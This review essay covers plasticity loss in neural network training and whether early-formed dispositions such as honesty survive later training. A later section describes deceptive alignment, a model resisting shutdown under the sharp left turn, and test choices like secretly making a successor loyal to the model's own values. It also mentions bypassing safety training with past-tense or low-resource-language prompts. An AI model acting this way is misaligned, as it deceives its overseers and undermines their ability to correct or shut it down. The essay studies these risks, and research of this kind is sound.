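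After early childhood, people find a second language harder to learn, and they rarely lose their first language if they stop hearing it, whereas younger children do. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning a first language is enough to produce these effects, and found that in language models it was not. The team could produce a critical period artificially by adding a regulariser partway through training to reduce the model's plasticity.

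This is consistent with the result for blurred images. A first language is rich, well-formed data, and much of what a model learns from it is useful for the second, whereas blur hides features that the network will need. Although the blur experiments show that a bad early phase can do harm, the language experiments suggest that an early phase need not be harmful just because it comes first.

### Overtrained language models

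After pretraining, developers fine-tune most language models on a smaller dataset, for example to follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They took OLMo-1B checkpoints from 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens into pretraining and fine-tuned both on the same instruction data. The later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower than the earlier one on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on a test of science questions, roughly the level of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. They did not see this in OLMo-7B, which had also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

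To find the reason, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Eventually, this growing sensitivity outweighed the gains from extra training.

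A linear network shows how this can happen without anything going wrong in pretraining. Springer and colleagues analysed one with two layers that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If σ is the strength of the newest feature, d the number of inputs and γ the size of the noise, then learning that feature changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

The feature lowers the loss by σ², but it also enlarges the weights, so the same noise now adds an extra 2dγ²σ to the loss. Suppose 2dγ² is 1. A feature of strength 3 can lower the loss after noise by up to 6, while a feature of strength 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25. The network has retained all its earlier features and keeps improving on its original task, but each weak feature it adds raises its loss after noise.

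The main problem with an overtrained model is that fine-tuning changes it too much, so it forgets abilities it learned in pretraining. This fragility is different from a loss of plasticity. In some of the experiments, the model also did worse on the fine-tuning task. A smaller learning rate in fine-tuning reduced the forgetting, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

### The learning rate and weight decay

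Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. Suppose the loss along one direction is (h/2)x², where h is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

x ← (1 − ηh) x

A gradient descent step with learning rate η moves the weights closer to a minimum along a given direction only if the curvature in that direction is below 2/η. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, or below 200 at 0.01. If fine-tuning then starts with a larger learning rate, the weights overshoot along any direction whose curvature is above the new limit, and the model moves away from the solution it had found.

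The prediction held in two models that kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end, SmolLM3-3B and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. Their sensitivity to noise stayed level and then rose steeply when the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, fine-tuning also began to cause much more forgetting at that point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning rate decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, but they say they can't claim causality.

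The small models trained by Springer and colleagues provide a test of this, because each one finished at a learning rate of zero regardless of how many tokens it was trained on. Their sensitivity still grew with longer training, which suggests that the number of tokens matters too. But longer runs also take more steps at low learning rates, so this result doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Runs of several lengths at a constant learning rate would separate them better.

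Weight decay in pretraining can also erase structure that the model no longer uses, and stronger decay erases it faster. At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the strength of the decay. This is a milder, continuous version of the shrinking in shrink-and-perturb. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a common default, a weight that gradients no longer maintain falls to 37% of its size in 10,000 steps. With λ = 1, this takes about 1,000 steps.

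In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied λ while pretraining models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Values above the default gave better results after fine-tuning. In four of the five groups of models, the best value for fine-tuning was also higher than the best for pretraining loss. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, pretraining loss was lowest at λ = 0.1, but reasoning performance after fine-tuning was best at 0.3. So a model with a slightly worse pretraining loss can be a better starting point, which can't be seen from the pretraining loss, just as the penalty in image classifiers couldn't be seen from training accuracy. Because the comparison measures only final performance on each task, it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from clearing out old structure or from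 learning better features in the first place.

### Continued pretraining

Fine-tuning is short and narrow, so continuing to train a language model on a large amount of new text is a closer parallel to a warm start. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a way of partly resetting networks, tests this on a GPT model of about 100 million parameters. The model trained first on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and then on a mixture of those articles and web text. When the first phase ran well past its best checkpoint, the second phase reached a higher loss. But a model with all its weights reset did no better than the warm-started one, whereas in image classifiers a full reset had been the baseline that other methods tried to beat.

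Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran the longest test so far, reported in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained transformers with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss on held-out text fell, and discarded the copy. The main training never included Vietnamese, so this tested how well each model could learn something new.

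At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. The 314-million-parameter model's average loss over the course of learning improved by more than 1.5%. In every model the trend eventually reversed. The two smallest declined from the end of the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model began to decline only after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. Larger models began to decline later, but the delay grew less than in proportion to their size. The team used the same learning rate in every cycle, apart from a warm-up, and reset the optimiser before each language, so neither a decaying learning rate nor stale optimiser settings can explain the decline.

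Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found inactive units, larger weights and collapsed attention heads alongside the loss of plasticity, but did not identify a cause. They report some loss even when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training.

### Abrupt and gradual change

Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly between one training step and the next, but real data seldom change like that. Liu and Mou tested whether the abruptness itself causes harm. One method replaced the old task's examples with the new task's a few at a time. Another gradually changed each image's old label into an equal mixture of all labels, and then into the new label.

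When the tasks changed abruptly, the MLP's accuracy on random labels dropped sharply after about 20 tasks. Making each change in two equal steps helped somewhat, and making it in steps of 2% kept accuracy nearly perfect for most of the sequence, with a small decline after task 35. The same pattern appeared in a language task, in which the first block of a small T5 transformer had to learn one letter cipher after another. Performance dropped sharply after about 12 ciphers with abrupt changes but remained stable with steps of 2%.

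Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the nearest good solution only a little, so gradient descent can follow it. An abrupt change can leave the weights far from any good solution and near a poor one. They prove this for an idealised case in which each step stretches the loss landscape slightly. Fading the labels might also help because the halfway point trains the network to be unsure about everything, which reduces its confidence much as shrinking does. But replacing examples a few at a time also preserved plasticity, without such a halfway point.

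Gradual change therefore greatly reduces the loss of plasticity, at least over 50 to 100 small tasks. But the multilingual models trained on an unchanging mixture still became slower learners after very long training, which suggests that gradual change doesn't prevent the loss entirely.

### Stages within one pretraining run

A language model's training data don't change when it moves from n-grams to induction. The model changes because it has learned the simpler patterns, and reducing its remaining errors requires learning something else. In this respect the transition is even gentler than Liu and Mou's gradual tasks, so results from abrupt task sequences probably overstate the harm that one stage does to the next.

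The image classifiers also passed through the same images hundreds of times and could memorise the first half. Language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so the loss on each new batch is close to a test loss. If an early stage made a model generalise worse, researchers could see the loss rise or stop falling. The mechanism behind inactive units may also apply poorly to language models. Liu and Mou cite work from 2026 which argues that the smooth activation functions and layer normalisation in transformers prevent most units from dying.

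A general loss of plasticity is also unlikely to influence the early stages, because they happen too soon. Induction heads form in Pythia within the first few billion tokens, and the 83-million-parameter multilingual model could still learn Vietnamese as well as ever after 240 billion. Loss of plasticity could more plausibly influence late changes or prevent some changes from happening. Carroll and colleagues listed it as one possible reason some of their regression models never switched to the memorising solution.

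An early solution can also delay the next stage without a general loss of plasticity, as the unigram solution may do in the Markov chain task. BERT was sensitive to when the researchers lifted the attention penalty, and competition between its two strategies explains this at least as well as a critical period would.

The Vietnamese test could distinguish these cases. Researchers could copy a model at several points before and during a plateau, train each copy on the same unrelated task at the same learning rate, and compare how fast the copies learn. If they all learn equally fast, the obstacle is the particular early solution. If the later copies learn more slowly, the model is losing plasticity. The learning rates must match because a lower rate can by itself make a late checkpoint look less able to learn, just as it made the last OLMo checkpoint look better at remembering facts.

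## What survives of behaviour shaped early in training

Loss of plasticity limits what a model can still learn. Developers who want a language model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests also have to worry that later training will undo what it has already learned. A tendency like honesty is a disposition if the model shows it across many situations, including ones that never came up in training.

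As a model becomes more capable, training could retain a disposition the model acquired early in pretraining, repurpose the components behind it, leave it unused or erase it. Most AI safety writing on this question is theoretical, but three studies, one from 2023 and two from 2026, have varied when a model is first trained on data meant to shape its behaviour.

### Path dependence

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) contrasts two accounts of training. With high path dependence, "different training runs can converge to very different models" depending on which structures form along the way, so an early disposition could shape everything after it. With low path dependence, similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution, determined by the data and the architecture, and an early disposition would make no difference.

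The evidence is mixed on path dependence, the extent to which the outcome of training depends on the path it took. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised in completely different ways, and reinforcement learning can succeed in one run and fail in the next. On the other hand, networks trained on arithmetic can go a long time without a good solution and then settle on the exact algorithm. Other research found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that perform well. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and described high and low path dependence as ends of a continuum.

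Most of this evidence concerns runs that differ only by chance. Whether early dispositions last may also depend partly on the order of the data, and training could give the same result for every random seed but a different one if that order changed.

Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it is trying to keep its own goal through training. In one of his examples, an agent trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the edge of the screen learned to seek the edge instead of the coin. If the designers now move the coin around, training penalises the early goal and should replace it. But if the agent already understands what training rewards, it could collect coins for now in order to go to the edge later. Its behaviour in training would match that of an agent that simply wants coins, so the two would have the same loss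 and the early goal might survive.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, also gives early dispositions a lasting role. It treats values as many separate tendencies, or shards, each active in certain situations and strengthened by past rewards. Early shards influence what an agent does, and therefore which experiences it learns from. This feedback occurs only when an agent's actions affect its training data, as in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the next batch of text is the same whatever the model predicts, so an early disposition can affect later learning only through the weights.

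### A jump in capability

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that AI systems will at some point begin to work well far outside their training conditions. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that their earlier alignment will fail at the same time.

Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so different systems tend to develop the same capabilities, but nothing comparable leads them to the goals their developers intended. A sufficiently general system can also work out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving nearly any goal, and Soares expects that conclusion to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

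Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led to offspring. Humans can now reason explicitly about reproduction, but they did not start eating for the sake of having descendants, and they invented contraception. Soares takes this to show that good behaviour under the old conditions does not carry over to new ones.

The analogy suggests, however, that early dispositions themselves can survive a jump in capability, as hunger and sexual desire did. People gained new options, and following the old drives no longer reliably leads to what selection had favoured. An early disposition towards honesty might likewise survive and still fail to produce the behaviour the model's developers wanted. Even a habit that loses to a stronger incentive may remain in the weights, like the bigram term in the "York" example. Soares's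 prediction about what will control behaviour leaves open what happens to the earlier structure.

Soares does not count current models' good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he admits that sceptics of his view are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the system. The experiments on timing cannot settle this because they involve ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning of fairly small models, with no jump of the kind Soares describes.

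### Feedback throughout training or only at the end

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In their most successful method, an automatic scorer rated each sentence of the training text, for example for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned what toxic text looks like, but starting its output with the "good" marker made it write non-toxic text. Its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

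The team then compared feedback throughout training with feedback in only the last half or the last tenth. Feedback throughout worked best on all three tasks, which were avoiding toxicity, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code. The models produced about 1.3 items of personal information per thousand characters with feedback throughout, 1.8 with feedback in the last half and 2.3 with feedback in the last tenth. The model with feedback throughout was also more resistant to adversarial prompts. It took ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts to bring it to the score that a model with late feedback reached after one.

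The amount of feedback changed along with its timing, since the two late schedules covered only half and a tenth as much text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is closely tied to the amount of feedback. They did not give the models the same safety training afterwards, so the study does not show whether the advantage would have lasted.

### Stories about AI, early and late

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effect of timing from that of amount. They generated millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

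Some models read the documents throughout, at about 1% of all text. Others read them only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end, where they made up half the text. All the models then went through the same post-training, which used example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. The test described a scenario and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor system loyal to the model's own values. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

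| Documents added | Amount | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI, at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
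| Misaligned AI, at the end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, later documents had a stronger effect in both directions, even though the models given documents late were trained on only an eleventh as many. The two late schedules used the same amount, so amount cannot explain the difference between them. Concentration might explain it, because the documents made up 1% of midtraining but half of the final billion tokens.

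Post-training raised the misalignment rate of all three models that had read about aligned AI, by 4 percentage points for the model that had read the documents throughout and by 18 and 14 points for the other two. Early exposure may have made the disposition harder to change, but that model also had eleven times as much exposure, which could have had the same effect. The early documents also made little difference to the final misalignment rate. The gap between 13.2% and 15.2% is small compared with the variation between wordings of the questions, and the two rates were 9.3% and 9.4% when a system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

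The results for misaligned AI are harder to reconcile with lasting early dispositions. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. This model's rate of misaligned choices had also fallen substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still being trained on the same kind of documents in the same proportion, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this. Midtraining also trained the models on multiple-choice questions, so part of the fall may reflect how they handled the test.

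Removing most discussion of AI from the web text had a weaker effect, lowering the misalignment rate by 14 points before post-training and by 4 to 10 points afterwards, depending on the system prompt. Post-training also eliminated most of the documents' effect on a personality test for traits such as narcissism. Training on text about aligned AI did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave badly in general. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

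### Safety data after a delay

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and one model never received any. Until the safety data was introduced, the models trained only on text with the harmful content removed. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and, in some versions, pages with a marker for harmful content.

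With ordinary sampling, the models that started receiving safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning, which also included safety examples. The model that never received safety data was the least safe before instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals, starting at 20% worked best.

The markers allow a second way of generating text, which considers several continuations at once and discards those that the model predicts will be followed by the harmful-content marker. With this method, using safety data from the start gave the safest results at all three stages. However, models given safety data starting at 20% or 60% were more robust against adversarial prompts optimised for each model.

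A later start also means less safety data. The model that started after 60% of training had 240 billion tokens of training on the mixture, compared with 600 billion for the one that started at the beginning. If only the amount mattered, the earliest start should always have been best. Sam and colleagues point out that it was not, which is a reasonable argument that timing matters too. But they compared only three starting points, and their error bars for ordinary sampling seem to come from sampling repeatedly from the same models. The error bars therefore probably don't include differences between training runs, which could produce an equally irregular ranking.

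They suggest, as a possible explanation, that safety data integrates more deeply once a model has stable representations of language and concepts. A disposition would then be building on an earlier capability. Their probes do not directly support this idea. A linear classifier separated harmful from safe text best when the safety data had been there from the start, especially with the markers. However, as with the n-gram probes, this does not show that the model uses the information.

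### Dispositions without continued support

After introducing value-related data, all three studies kept using it until the end of pretraining. They can show whether starting early adds anything, but not whether a disposition survives after the data that produced it stops. Shinnick and colleagues did stop their early data, but that data taught a model to track a stack and was unrelated to values.

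This limits what circuits can tell us about dispositions. Suppose a model has to predict whether an AI system in a text accepts being shut down. Let p be the probability it gives to "accepts", and let f be the share of such passages in which the system does accept. For each of these passages, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of "accepts" is

p − f

so training moves p towards f. If 95% of the systems in the early text accept shutdown and only 50% of those in the later text do, the later text pushes p down from 0.95 towards 0.5. If the later text never mentions shutdown, there is no push in either direction, and p changes only as a side effect of other learning.

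For a bigram such as "York City", f stays about the same and the pair comes up often, so training keeps restoring the prediction. Evidence that finished models still contain a good bigram predictor is therefore little help in predicting what happens to a disposition that later text contradicts or rarely exercises. Such a disposition may fade, as the invented facts in the OLMo experiment did between exposures.

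A disposition can also apply to more situations than a fact does. Tice and colleagues kept a second set of scenarios, taken from textbooks, for which they generated no documents. Training on documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining still reduced the misalignment rate on these scenarios from 40% to 6% before post-training. What the model learned extended beyond the situations in the documents, so a wider range of text might help to maintain it.

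The loss of copying in the labelling transformer is a closer analogy than the bigram predictor, because the model's answers on the training data hardly changed when recall replaced copying. An honest model and a deceptively aligned one would be equally hard to tell apart in training. But the labelling transformer was tiny and had nothing resembling a goal. The image classifiers first trained on blurred photographs show that an early phase can have lasting effects, although the effect in their case was a loss of accuracy.

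More direct evidence that earlier behaviour survives comes from training models further after post-training. Sam and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the effects of safety training. Tice and colleagues report that Ji and colleagues (2025) found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Both results suggest that post-training leaves some earlier tendencies unused rather than erasing them. But they concern pretraining as a whole and do not show that its first part had any special influence.

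None of the three timing studies traced the components behind a disposition, so they provide no evidence on repurposing. A model that refuses harmful requests at the end of training may be using components that formed early or ones that post-training built from scratch. The released models from *Alignment Pretraining* would be good candidates for tracing these components because they share an architecture and differ mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Further runs could confine the documents about AI to the first tenth of pretraining and follow them with either ordinary text or text that never discusses AI. If the disposition faded only with ordinary text, the likely cause would be that later text about AI contradicted the early documents. If it faded equally with both, the cause would seem to be the lack of continued training on it.

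### Whether to fix it in post

Developers can also ignore how a disposition formed and correct the finished model. Biderman and colleagues argue against relying on such corrections in their 2026 position paper, whose subtitle begins *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They point out that users can often get around safety training by asking a question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the model's bias in place. They also cite evidence from 2025 that bias learned in pretraining persists through fine-tuning.

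They want researchers to explain why training produces such behaviour, and propose three measures of progress. Researchers should first be able to predict a property of a model before training ends, then adjust the training while it is under way, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

Biderman and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that engineering has succeeded without a theory, to which they reply that its successes do not reliably carry over to the next scale. The second is that neural networks are too complex for theory. They reply that scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training budget, are already useful although incomplete. The third is that AI systems will automate the research, but Biderman and colleagues warn that this could produce better models that nobody understands. The last is that harm from deployed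 systems needs attention now. They accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but they blame many recurring safety failures on the habit of patching.

The timing experiments strengthen this last objection. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added in a final billion tokens, so a developer could improve an existing model without understanding its early training. But the experiments also produced several results that the researchers could not explain. For example, one model became less misaligned after being trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout, which a developer relying on the recipe alone would have had no reason to expect.

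Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed a more specific plan for intervening during training in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They hoped to detect the transitions in which new structure forms, and ideally to prevent misaligned values from forming or to stop the run. In a comment on the proposal, John Wentworth argued that sudden transitions matter most for safety because they leave observers no time to extrapolate. The proposal lists ways it could fail, for example if most of the important structure forms gradually or if transitions happen too often to be worth tracking.

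The later work on the two-layer language model determined when n-gram prediction and induction formed, but these are much easier to measure than values. The nearest equivalent for a disposition comes from Tice and colleagues, who tracked misalignment rates during midtraining. The rates usually reached their final level early in that stage, but the checkpoints were 8.4 billion tokens apart, too far to tell whether the change was sudden.
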